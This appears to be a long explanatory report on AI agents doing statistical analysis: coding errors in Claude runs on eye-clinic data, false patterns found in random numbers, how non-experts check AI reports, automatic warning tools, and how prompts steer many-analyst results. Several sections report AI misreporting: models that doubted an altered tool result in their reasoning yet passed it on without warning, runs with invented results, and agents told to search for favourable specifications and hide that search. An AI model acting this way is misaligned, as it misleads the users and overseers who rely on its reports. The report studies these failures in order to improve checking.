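The most detailed account of such mistakes is Keane (2026), *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*. The study used records from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on 7,802 eyes with a disease that damages central vision. Other researchers had already published an analysis of these records and their code, so Keane's team had figures to compare against. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the data 27 times. In nine runs, Claude only suggested research questions. In another nine, it received the aims of the published study, wrote its own plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it followed a plan the researchers had written, and one of those runs failed completely.

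One aim was to estimate how long eyes took to reach a score of 70 letters on a sight chart. The published analysis included 5,978 eyes. When Claude wrote its own plan, six of the nine runs used only 5,794, and the study's table of results gives the same number for a seventh. The code kept only the cases beyond a certain limit and dropped the 184 exactly on it. Repeating the analysis would not have exposed the mistake, because the repeat runs made it too. In a separate session without the data, Claude recalled the published figure of 5,978, but in the analysis it reported 5,794 and did not correct it.

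Omitting the eyes barely changed the result here. The typical time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years, depending on which eyes the code included. The same mistake could matter more in the housing data, where code that kept only waits of more than zero days would drop every same-day repair. If White tenants received most of those repairs, the gap between the groups would look smaller than it is.

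Five runs reported a result in unusual units. The published analysis gave a hazard ratio of 1.434 for eyesight at the start of treatment. This means that for every five extra letters an eye could read at the start, the rate of reaching 70 letters was about 43% higher. Claude reported 1.075, which is the ratio for a single letter. Hazard ratios multiply, so the figure for five letters is:

1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 = 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44

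The two results therefore agree, but a reader who compared 1.075 with the published 1.434 would wrongly conclude that starting eyesight mattered much less than earlier researchers had thought. A reader who noticed the unit and multiplied 7.5% by five would also get the wrong answer, 37.5%.

Claude's written plans were a poor guide to its code, so a non-expert who approved a plan could not rely on Claude to carry it out. All nine plans chose suitable statistical methods. The most detailed one left the number of injections out of the formula, but the code included it, and the hazard ratio fell to 1.329. The vaguest plan led to one of the best analyses, with the right number of eyes and a ratio of 1.427. When the researchers supplied a full plan, seven of the eight completed runs used the right number of eyes. Their plan also gave the reason for leaving injections out of the formula, yet Claude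 often included them, and in four of the eight runs the ratio came out between 1.22 and 1.26. The lowest of these makes the effect of starting eyesight look half as large as it should.

One run got a result backwards, reporting that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time. Claude called this paradoxical, then offered an explanation instead of looking for a fault in the code. Another run's summary said that one drug restored vision better than its rival, although the published analysis had found no such difference. A clinician rated 8 of the 17 written summaries as satisfactory in every respect, 7 as having minor problems, and these two as having serious ones.

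A researcher with six years' experience of clinical data analysis found these errors by working with the published code, and the original analyst confirmed them. Most users have neither that experience nor published code to check against. Even the published analysis did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient, and some of its variables violated an assumption of the statistical method. Claude's runs repeated the first fault and never tested for the second.

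The study covers one already cleaned dataset and one model that newer ones have since surpassed, so it can't show how often current models make these mistakes.

### Patterns in random numbers

An AI analyst can also report a pattern that isn't there without making any coding mistake. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes inventing 100 people and giving them random values for five personal characteristics and six kinds of behaviour. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether the data contained anything interesting. It reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities, a result that chance alone would produce 1.9% of the time, and drew a graph of it.

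Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many things it had compared. Claude counted about 25 tests and applied the Bonferroni correction, here by multiplying the probability by the number of tests:

25 × 1.9% = 47.5%

The AI withdrew the finding and reported that no result in the data would remain significant after correction for multiple testing. With 25 independent tests on random numbers, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level is about 72%, so a false pattern was likely.

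A fresh session with the same random data produced new patterns. The main one was that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, and Claude added reasons why this might be so and why it mattered. Chance alone would produce a result this extreme only 0.01% of the time, or 0.25% after correction for 25 tests. A user who had learned from the first false finding to ask about multiple tests would therefore still have been misled. The result may have been a fluke, or Claude may have used a test that did not suit the data. Two informal sessions can't show how often this happens.

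The 5% threshold itself can mislead people. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, asked thirteen models about a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. The question was which drug gave a new patient the better chance of recovery. Most models chose Drug A much more often when the trial's probability was 4.9% than when it was 5.1%, although the evidence is almost the same. If nothing else is known about the drugs, the chance that Drug A is better is roughly:

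1 − (probability ÷ 2)

That gives 97.55% in the first case and 97.45% in the second. Adding the American Statistical Association's warning against this mistake to the prompt did not help. Researchers often make the same mistake, so the models may have learned it from published papers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, apart from one released in January 2025, so the results may not apply to current models. The mistake would matter to a housing manager, who might read "no significant difference" as proof that Black and White tenants wait equally long.

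### Whether users notice

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave 10 people good reasons to look for errors in AI-written data analyses. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an invented television company, written by Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. Instead of the code, they saw a plain-language account of the methods and results, which the researchers had edited so that it described the code accurately.

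A highlighted note on every task warned participants that the AI often made mistakes. They had to restate the AI's method in their own words and list any shortcomings. The three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee.

Participants did not catch any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. In one analysis, the AI had to find out how sales would change for prices between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. In another, it had to find the conditions that would maximise sales, but it considered only values within the company's past range. Nobody pointed out that the company could spend more on advertising than it ever had before. Most participants also did not object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering the season, which marketing staff know is important.

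Participants did find many real flaws, about 72% of them technical, but different people found different ones. Suppose half of all readers would catch a particular flaw. If a manager and two colleagues read the report independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of them will catch it. If only one reader in ten would catch it, the chance is 27%.

The study was small, the model was weak by current standards, and participants could not question the AI. In the consulting trial, people who could use ChatGPT found far more mistakes in a flawed plan than people without it, so similar help might have improved the results here. Virk and Liu also did not ask data scientists to review the same reports, and experts might have missed some of the flaws too.

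### How people check

Training does not guarantee that someone will catch an error. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 employees of a large software company check the work of an early AI analyst from OpenAI. All had experience of data analysis, though one had never written code. They could see the AI's explanation, its code and the data at each step. Eight of the ten tasks contained an error. In one, the AI was asked how many different products customers had returned, but it counted the total number of units.

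Most participants began by checking what the AI had done. When something looked wrong, they often turned to the data and checked whether it made sense. Many of these checks needed little statistical knowledge. One participant checked whether percentages added up to 100. Another saw *Jurassic World* in a list that should have contained only Bollywood films, and a third suspected that 2,800 flights in a day was too many. People who did not know the programming language could often follow the steps if they had worked with data in another language.

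Even so, in at least 5 of the 39 checks of a flawed analysis, the participant noticed nothing wrong. Some checks also gave false reassurance. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then accepted the answer because it matched. It was bound to match, because the explanation contained the same misunderstanding as the answer. A useful check compares the result with something that did not come from the AI.

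In September and October 2025, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 18 people who make data visualizations, mostly about how they use language models at work (*Vibe Analysis*, 2026). Eight said they looked for visible errors, which one called the "sniff test". Five checked a few individual data points, and five compared summary figures, such as the highest and lowest values, with the original data. Only two mentioned reading through the code. The interviews record what people remembered to mention, and don't show how many errors these habits catch.

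The table applies the sniff test to errors described so far.

| Error | Would it look wrong? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 184 eyes missing | No | Counting the eyes that should qualify |
| Injections included in the formula | No, because 1.26 looks as plausible as 1.43 | Comparing the formula in the code with the plan |
| Better eyesight linked to a shorter period of good vision | Yes, to someone who knows the subject | Asking whether the direction makes sense |
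| Units counted in place of products | Probably not | Counting the returned products in a spreadsheet |
| Missing dates coded as 9999 and read as days | Yes, if the report gives the longest wait | Looking at the highest and lowest values |
| A pattern in random numbers | No | Looking for the same pattern in new data |

A non-expert could do several of these checks. A spreadsheet filter can count the cases that should qualify, and anyone who works with tenants would question a wait of 27 years. But to compare a formula with a plan, the user has to be able to read both.

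### Why people accept wrong results

People may accept a wrong answer even after they begin to doubt it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people working with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers instructed the chatbot to make plausible errors and to defend them if anyone objected. Participants ranked equipment for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarized a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. In the ranking task, one group that relied heavily on the chatbot paused for a long time before asking it for help, then adopted its answers anyway.

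This fits the idea that a fluent explanation can remove a person's doubt without addressing the reason for it. The evidence is weak, because the group had only nine people and the researchers found it by searching through many patterns of behaviour. None of the tasks was a data analysis, but AI analysts do supply such explanations, as Claude did for the backwards result in the eye-clinic study and for Kucharski's random numbers.

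Omissions are harder to notice than mistakes. Virk and Liu's participants more often objected to something the AI had done wrong than to something it had left out. In one task, the AI had to create new variables to help predict sales, and no participant named one that it should have included. Readers can compare a wrong statement with what they know, but to notice a missing step they have to imagine a better analysis, and non-experts seldom know what one would contain.

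Checking also takes the time that people hoped to save. In the trip-planning task used by Liu and colleagues, the people who relied most on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. More careful users did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. They were also more likely to begin by reading the task closely. The researchers had set a 15-minute limit so that people would need the chatbot to finish, which left little time for thorough checking. Deadlines at work can have the same effect. Keane calls the time needed to audit code line by line a "time-tax", but a non-expert can't do that audit however much time is available.

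People also overestimate how well they have done with AI. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland and their colleagues gave 500 people reasoning problems from the American law-school admission test, let half of them use ChatGPT, and offered extra money to those who judged their own performance accurately. According to Live Science's *The more that people use AI*, ChatGPT users at every skill level overestimated their results, and those who knew the most about AI overestimated them the most. ChatGPT users usually accepted an answer after a single prompt.

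When people take such tests without AI, the weakest performers tend to overrate themselves most. ChatGPT helped everyone to some degree and narrowed the differences in skill, which may be why overconfidence was so evenly spread. The test used logic problems rather than data analysis, but the consulting trial also found that using ChatGPT made people too optimistic about tasks it usually failed. Experience with the tool may therefore do little to prevent overconfidence.

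An AI may not tell users when it has reason to doubt a result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested this by secretly altering the results that 14 models received from their tools. In one test, the models could run code to solve arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided the code's output by a factor of between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half of the problems. On average, the models gave the altered number as their answer 35.5% of the time, and 33.5% of the time on problems they had solved correctly without the tool. Rates ranged from 4.9% for the best model to 60.4% for the worst.

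In some runs, a model questioned the output in its reasoning and even stated the correct value, but still gave the user the wrong one without a warning. Real code seldom produces arithmetic errors like these, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary analyses. The reasoning is more informative because it shows that a model may notice a problem and still give the user a report with no warnings.

### Clearer reports and better questions

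Virk and Liu ran a second survey with 18 new participants to test two changes to the reports. The first was to break each analysis into separate, numbered steps. Eight of nine people who read the steps noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five of ten who read ordinary paragraphs. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 14% of the time. Separate steps made no substantial difference for the other flaws.

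The second change was to list two alternatives under each step, such as another way to measure errors in a forecast. Only four of the nine people who saw these alternatives noticed the single price, and two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical. On four of the eight tasks, however, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. Those flaws had little to do with the alternatives listed, so the lists may have prompted people to think harder. With only nine people per version, the groups may also have differed by chance.

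A list of assumptions may be more useful to a non-expert than a list of methods. Gu and colleagues observed that participants often noticed errors faster when the AI had stated how it understood the data. In one task, the AI wrote that it assumed a column called "2021" contained each hotel's rank that year. The column contained something else, which participants could see from the description of the data. The researchers did not compare the same task with and without stated assumptions, so the size of the benefit is unknown. But asking the AI to list its assumptions is easy, and a housing manager could judge the answer without knowing any statistics.

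Users can also ask the AI to check its own work. When Keane's team told Claude to test the assumptions behind its methods, it did so in 17 of 18 runs, compared with none of the original runs. A non-expert would not know which tests to request, but a developer could build the request into the software. A general instruction can help too. Yang and colleagues found that telling models to verify their tools' results made them less likely to pass on altered results, with little loss of accuracy when the results were correct.

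### Automatic warnings

Another remedy is to have a second AI look for problems. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a system that follows an AI analyst as it works, summarizes each step and adds a warning to any that look suspicious. The user can ask what a warning means and choose from several suggested fixes.

The researchers tested MUSE with 15 people, nine of whom had little training in computing. Each had two prediction tasks, such as identifying customers who were likely to cancel a phone contract. Five people used MUSE. Five used a display based on an earlier system, DiLLS, which gave summaries and the same kinds of warnings as MUSE, but users had to make repairs elsewhere. The other five saw only the raw log of what the AI analyst did.

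| | Raw log | DiLLS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Warnings shown in total | none | 39 | 36 |
| Warnings resolved per person | none shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Average confidence rating | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

Making repairs easier led people to resolve more than three times as many warnings, but they still left over half unresolved. The extra repairs did not lead to more correct analyses than DiLLS did. This may be because nine out of ten analyses were already correct, which left little room for improvement, or because many warnings concerned minor problems.

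Participants' confidence did not match their success. People using DiLLS completed nine of ten tasks correctly but were the least confident, while those using the raw log failed half of theirs and were more confident. People using MUSE were much more confident than either group. Groups of five are too small to give precise figures, but a tool that makes people more confident in their results without making the results more accurate could add to the overconfidence found in the Aalto study.

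Reading everything carefully also had no clear benefit. The four participants who did so completed seven of their eight tasks correctly, and the three who largely trusted the AI completed five of six. If an AI analyst is usually right, trusting it will usually work, which may be why people get into the habit.

Users of MUSE responded very differently to different kinds of warning. They asked for seven repairs after warnings about the method, such as a warning that a forecast had been tested on only one portion of the data. That problem has a standard solution, which users could accept with a click. Warnings about what the data meant led to only two repairs and one question, although unchecked assumptions about the data, such as what a column contains, accounted for 56% of all warnings. The forecasting problem accounted for 12%.

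The participants may have ignored these warnings because they were working with strangers' data and couldn't find out what a column meant. Someone who works in the organization can ask, as the housing manager could ask how the city records waiting times. But the warning system would first have to flag the problem, and Chen and colleagues' system checks only for the types of problem its designers listed in advance.

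## The case that sound AI analyses still disagree

Suppose the housing manager's AI analyst makes no errors. Black tenants wait 12 days on average for a repair, and White tenants wait 10. The city takes 13 days to reach its older buildings and 9 days to reach its newer ones, whoever lives there. Three quarters of the requests from Black tenants come from older buildings, compared with a quarter of those from White tenants:

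Black tenants: (0.75 × 13) + (0.25 × 9) = 12 days

White tenants: (0.25 × 13) + (0.75 × 9) = 10 days

An analysis of all the requests finds that Black tenants wait two days longer than White tenants, while one that compares tenants in the same type of building finds no gap. Both are correct, and a model could reasonably report either. The manager can use the first to see whether Black tenants wait longer overall, and the second to see whether the city serves them more slowly than White tenants in similar buildings.

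Some researchers think catching errors is not enough. The same dataset can be analyzed in many defensible ways to answer the same question, and a user who sees only one result can't tell how much it depends on the choice of analysis.

### Twenty-nine teams and one set of red cards

The best-known evidence comes from human analysts. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give dark-skinned players red cards, which send a player off. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had met during their careers. Two people rated skin tone from photographs, available for about three quarters of the players. Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players received significantly more red cards, and nine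 found no significant difference.

The teams' results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a red card for players with very dark and very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Because red cards are rare, the median result of 1.31 means that the darkest-skinned players were about 31% more likely to get one. The table shows six of the 29 results. All the teams adjusted for the number of games played, and the second column gives the number of other factors they adjusted for.

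| Team | Other factors | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.49 to 1.60 | no |
| 31 | 6 | 1.12 | 0.88 to 1.43 | no |
| 6 | 6 | 1.28 | 0.77 to 2.13 | no |
| 30 | 3 | 1.28 | 1.04 to 1.57 | yes |
| 8 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.17 to 1.65 | yes |
| 27 | 1 | 2.93 | 0.11 to 78.66 | no |

Adjusting for a player's club and league could change a team's result. Some clubs may play more roughly than others, and if they also employ more dark-skinned players, a comparison that ignores clubs could make a difference in playing style look like referee bias. But the data listed only each player's current club, while the red cards came from his whole career, so the adjustment could attribute a card he received in Spain to his current club in England. One team leader found that this adjustment might explain why some teams had no significant result. The organisers asked the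 ten teams that had used it to rerun their analyses without it, then let each team decide which version to keep.

Position on the field raises a different problem. Some positions involve more risky tackles, so it makes sense that twenty teams adjusted for position if the question is whether referees treat similar players differently. A team that wanted to know only whether dark-skinned players get more red cards had no need to adjust. The research question could be read either way, like the manager's question about waiting times.

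Teams also had to deal with players and referees who appeared in the data many times. One bad-tempered player can account for several cards, so his records are not independent evidence. Eight teams adjusted their margins of error for this, and four of them found a significant effect. Fifteen estimated how much individual players or referees varied, and twelve of them found a significant effect. Five teams ignored the problem, which is more like a mistake than a reasonable difference in method.

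The split of 20 to 9 makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Teams 6 and 30 produced the same estimate and differed only in how precise they thought it was. Twenty of the 29 estimates were between 1.18 and 1.48, and the two largest had very wide intervals. By the end, 78% of the analysts agreed that the relationship was positive and that its cause was unknown. Fewer favoured referee bias as the explanation, since dark-skinned players might differ from others in ways the data did not record.

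Neither the teams' expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their methods explained the spread in results. The team leaders' initial beliefs about referees were not significantly related to their results, though with 29 teams the study could have missed a moderate link.

### The same prompt, ten times

AI analyses of the same question can reach different results. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) gave six models a task that a manager might give a junior analyst. The models had to combine 12 years of records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identify reappointments, and estimate whether the reappointment rate rose or fell with the number of appointments a department made. The researchers ran each model ten times with each combination of two prompt styles and four temperature settings, for a total of 480 attempts.

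The estimated slopes differed in size and even in direction. Most were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as was the slope in a human's analysis, and a slope near zero can change sign without changing the conclusion. But a few runs would have led a reader to report a significant relationship. The results still varied when the temperature was set to zero.

Much of the variation came from how the scripts prepared the data. They sorted the records differently, so they counted different appointments as a person's first. Some kept records that named no department, and others dropped them. Few reports would mention such details. The models wrote their code in one attempt without seeing any results. The analyses might vary less if an agent could inspect its output, or they might vary more because the agent would find more choices to make.

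### Telling the analyst what to find

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested whether instructions could push the results in a chosen direction. They used the referee data, a trial of whether AI help slows programmers down, and a long-running American election survey. For each dataset, they fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate. Four models from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family then analysed the data under five sets of instructions:

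- A neutral request for a rigorous analysis.
- The same request, with the suspicion that the hypothesis is probably false.
- The same request, with the conviction that it is true.
- An order to search many specifications and present the most favourable defensible one.
- A stronger version of that order, which also told the analyst not to mention it in the report.

A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and its output. It approved 3,303 of 4,946 runs, or 67%. Some rejected runs had invented results, and others estimated the wrong quantity. The auditor rejected between 21% and 23% of runs under the three milder instructions, but 53% and 57% under the two orders to find support.

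The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strongest order than under the sceptical instructions, by 34 percentage points for the election survey, 66 for the programming trial, and an amount in between for the referee data. Removing the runs that the AI check rejected narrowed these differences but did not eliminate them. An AI check can therefore catch much of the more aggressive searching and still approve enough favourable analyses to give users the answer they want.

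These figures compare two extremes, and few users would tell an analyst to find support by any means and hide that it had done so. Analysts who merely believed or doubted the hypothesis differed modestly in their results. Bertran and colleagues note that this matches the weak link between prior beliefs and results in studies of human analysts.

### Opposing beliefs about immigration

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) begins with an earlier study in which human teams used the same international survey data to ask whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Among the 42 teams with a clear stance, those favouring immigration tended to find that it raises support, while those opposing it tended to find that it lowers support. The two groups' average estimates of the effect of a one-point rise in the immigrant share differed by 2.8 percentage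 points of support.

Miao and colleagues gave the question to AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some agents received a paragraph stating that immigration benefits society, and others received one stating that it strains public services. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to find a particular result. The two groups' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. Opposing beliefs also changed the results on three other questions, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

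The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. The agents still produced a gap of 0.8 points. Their choices alone could therefore create disagreement even when the data contained no real link.

Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 as its main finding. In the first round, the opposing groups got nearly the same results, but the gap grew as the agents explored. In one case, two agents got almost identical negative estimates and responded differently, each in a way that a careful analyst could. The agent opposed to immigration treated the estimates as a finding, while the one in favour suspected that differences between countries had distorted them and planned further adjustments.

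Agents could also measure immigration in different ways. Analyses that used the share of residents born abroad usually found a negative effect, while those that used recent migration more often found a positive one. The agents that favoured immigration used recent migration more often. When selecting one result, agents on both sides tended to pick one that suited their belief better than the average of their last round, which widened the gap further.

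A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Human researchers can search selectively too, but each extra specification takes them time and skill.

### How sound the analyses were

Of the 160 final reports, 137 (86%) passed review by a different company's AI. Researchers with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of them, and a majority of the three reviewers passed 31 (78%). Neither side's reports failed the AI review significantly more often, so poor work by one side doesn't explain the gap.

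These pass rates set a fairly low bar for calling an analysis sound. Another agent had already repaired some faults before the review, and reviewers read a structured summary rather than the code. They failed an analysis only for an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the AI agreed with their majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. If the AI passed 86% of those 40 reports, unrelated judgments would agree about as often:

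(0.86 × 0.78) + (0.14 × 0.22) ≈ 0.70

The reviews are therefore weak evidence that every approved analysis was good. They are better evidence that even trained readers with a detailed summary could seldom identify a disqualifying fault in these reports, which matters more to a non-expert. Those readers also could not have learned about the other 99 results from a summary.

### Whether belief alone is enough

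Bertran and colleagues found that stated belief shifts conclusions modestly, while Miao and colleagues found that it is enough to produce opposing ones. A likely explanation is that Miao and colleagues required a longer search. They required 100 specifications and a single choice at the end, and they reminded each agent of its perspective before every round. Analysts in the other study could revise their work for up to an hour, but they didn't have to search that widely unless the instructions asked for support. The explanation also fits the first round of the immigration experiment, when little searching had been done and belief had almost no effect.

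The prompts were also worded differently. The agents in the immigration study held strong political views and were told to trust their own judgment about which findings were credible. Bertran and colleagues told the analysts who believed the hypothesis to expect the data to confirm it, but to be open about how strong the support was.

Two other differences explain less. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, which leaves less room for choice, but Miao and colleagues saw a similar gap when they fixed it too. One study also counted verdicts while the other compared estimates, but the immigration agents disagreed even more in statistical significance than in the size of their estimates, so their verdicts would probably have differed too.

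A third experiment, reported in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), used the same immigration question and survey. It found that a stated belief changed the agents' choice of methods but not their estimates or verdicts. An earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, describes agents that wrote a research plan before analysing the data. If they did not then search for one headline result over ten rounds, belief had fewer opportunities to affect the outcome. No study has varied only the length of the search, so this explanation remains an inference.

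The evidence on direct requests is more consistent. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked for findings that supported the hypothesis, one agent's rate of supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90%. Its estimates stayed essentially the same, so most of the change was in how it interpreted them. The earlier draft identifies that agent as Claude Code and reports that OpenAI's Codex hardly changed. A statistician could check the conclusion against the estimates, but a non-expert is likely to read only the conclusion.

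### Asking about race with an answer in mind

None of these experiments tested ordinary users who ask leading questions about race. The referee runs came closest, because their hypothesis concerned skin colour, but researchers wrote the instructions and made the strongest ones far more explicit than most users would. Applying the findings to the housing manager is therefore an inference.

A manager who writes "I suspect Black tenants wait longer" and accepts the first answer has probably not changed that answer much by stating the suspicion. "Find evidence that Black tenants wait longer" and "show that our repair service treats everyone equally" are closer to the orders that changed many verdicts. With the figures for the older and newer buildings, the request for evidence of longer waits would push the AI towards the two-day gap, and the request to show equal treatment would push it towards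 the comparison within buildings. Either report could be accurate in every number and still mislead the city council.

Follow-up questions may be riskier than the first one. If the manager dislikes the first result, they can easily ask the model to adjust for the type of building, then leave out emergencies, then use the median wait, and stop when the answer looks right. Each request could be reasonable in itself, but the manager would be exploring and selecting results, as the immigration agents did, perhaps without realizing it.

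Starting again in a new session offers the same temptation. If one run in ten supports a claim, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs supports it is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Ten runs at $1.68 each would cost about $17. A council that saw only the favourable report would have no way to know about the other nine.

### Placing one result among many

AI can repeat an analysis with little effort, which also makes it possible to show how much the results vary. Researchers have long recommended reporting many specifications together, but a person had to list and run them. Cui and Alexander advise running any AI analysis several times, with models from at least two companies. Bertran and colleagues want authors to publish their prompts along with the range of results.

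Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. They collect results from many AI runs, remove those that fail review, and calculate:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

Suppose the manager reports the two-day gap, and 200 alternative analyses of the same spreadsheet pass review. If 4 find a gap of two days or more and 196 find a smaller one, the smaller share is 4 ÷ 200, or 2%, and m is twice that, 0.04. The m-value concerns how much results vary between analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value, the probability that a significance test produces, concerns how much they would vary by chance if the analysis stayed the same.

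For the immigration question, 60 runs costing about $100 in total produced 4,392 specifications that passed review. The middle 95% of their estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% interval of a single analysis. The margin of error from a single analysis therefore understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out the choice of specification.

The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 human analyses of the same data. If people had reported typical analyses, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues consider this a sign of selective reporting. The excess may also reflect a difference between people and agents, because about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents had not tried.

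A result with a low m-value can still be correct. If nearly all the AI runs compared tenants in the same building, the two-day gap would look extreme even though it correctly answers whether Black tenants wait longer. The m-value also depends on which models and prompts produced the comparison set. When OpenAI's Codex replaced Claude, 93% of the human reports stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold, which is reassuring for that dataset.

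### What repetition asks of a non-expert

A housing manager is unlikely to build 4,392 specifications, but can paste the same neutral question into several new sessions. A few runs are often not enough. If one run in five reaches a different conclusion, three runs will miss it about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and ten will miss it about 11% of the time. The manager also has to keep every result and compare the sizes of the estimates as well as the conclusions, since two runs can both find a two-day gap but differ on whether it is significant.

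Interpreting the spread is harder. If half the runs show a two-day gap and half show none, the one-day average is not the result of either comparison. The manager needs to know which choice in the analysis caused the split, and can ask the model to identify it. Deciding between the two comparisons then depends more on what the city wants to find out than on statistics. Other choices, such as how to allow for tenants who make several requests, would still need an expert.

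Writing down the intended comparison before seeing any results can narrow the spread. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts one human team's documented method from the referee study and let them depart from it where needed. The AI estimates clustered around the team's original result. That method came from experienced researchers, but a manager could at least specify which tenants to compare, over what period, and whether to compare them within buildings.

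Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of a correct result than it looks, because the runs may share a mistake, as many did in the eye-clinic analysis. Checking the result with a second company's model would help only if that model made different mistakes.

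## How racial bias in AI labels distorts the results of an analysis

A model that labels texts can introduce mistakes into the data before the analysis begins, and running the analysis several times can't remove them. If the model makes different mistakes with different groups, the results can show a difference between the groups even where none exists.

### How unequal errors become a gap

Suppose the housing manager wonders whether some tenants wait longer because they describe their repairs less clearly, and asks a model to label each message as clear or unclear. Two figures describe how well the model does this. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of clear messages that it labels as clear, and specificity (Sp) is the share of unclear messages that it labels as unclear. If a share p of a group's messages really is clear, the model will report:

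labelled clear = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first part counts the clear messages that the model recognizes, and the second counts the unclear ones that it wrongly passes. If groups A and B write equally clearly, p is the same for both. Subtracting group B's figure from group A's leaves:

false gap = (SeA − SeB) × p + (SpB − SpA) × (1 − p)

The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not come from any real model.

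| | Standard English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that are really clear | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Messages labelled clear | 58% | 44% |
| Labels that are correct | 90% | 80% |

With standard English as group A, the formula gives:

(0.9 − 0.7) × 0.6 + (0.95 − 0.9) × 0.4 = 0.12 + 0.02 = 14 percentage points

A significance test does not detect biased labels. If 300 of the 2,000 messages are in AAVE, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tries. The gap comes from the labels rather than from chance, so collecting more messages would only make the false finding look more certain.

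The same errors can also hide a real difference between the groups. If 81.5% of the AAVE messages and 60% of the others were clear, the model would label 58% of the messages in each group as clear.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes these systematic errors from random ones, which push labels in no consistent direction. If the model had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for every group, a real 10-point gap between groups would shrink to 8 points in the results, but no gap would appear where none existed.

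### Why a routine check looks reassuring

A careful manager might read 100 messages at random and compare them with the model's labels. AAVE messages make up 15% of the total, so the expected accuracy is:

(0.85 × 90%) + (0.15 × 80%) = 88.5%

Most people would accept that. The sample would contain about 15 AAVE messages, and the model would get 12 of them right, which is too few to tell 80% from 90%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% standard, the manager needs:

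messages per group ≈ 7.84 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 196

That is roughly 200 messages in each dialect. The first number in the formula is a constant that depends on the chosen standard and the chance of detection.

But the spreadsheet records race, not dialect. If only Black tenants write in AAVE, and they do so in 30% of their messages, the model's accuracy is 87% for Black tenants and 90% for White tenants. Detecting that difference would take nearly 1,800 messages from each group, and the spreadsheet has only 1,000 from each. The false gap also shrinks to 30% of 14 points, or 4.2 points, which is just short of significant in this dataset but would be significant in one twice the size. A manager who sorted the messages by dialect would have a much better chance of seeing the problem.

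Equal accuracy across groups doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose half of each group's messages are clear. In one group, the model correctly labels 90% of the clear messages and 80% of the unclear ones. In the other, it correctly labels 80% of the clear messages and 90% of the unclear ones. It is right 85% of the time for both groups, yet it labels 55% of the first group's messages as clear and only 45% of the second's, a false gap of 10 points. A check for bias therefore has to count both clear messages labeled unclear and unclear messages labeled clear.

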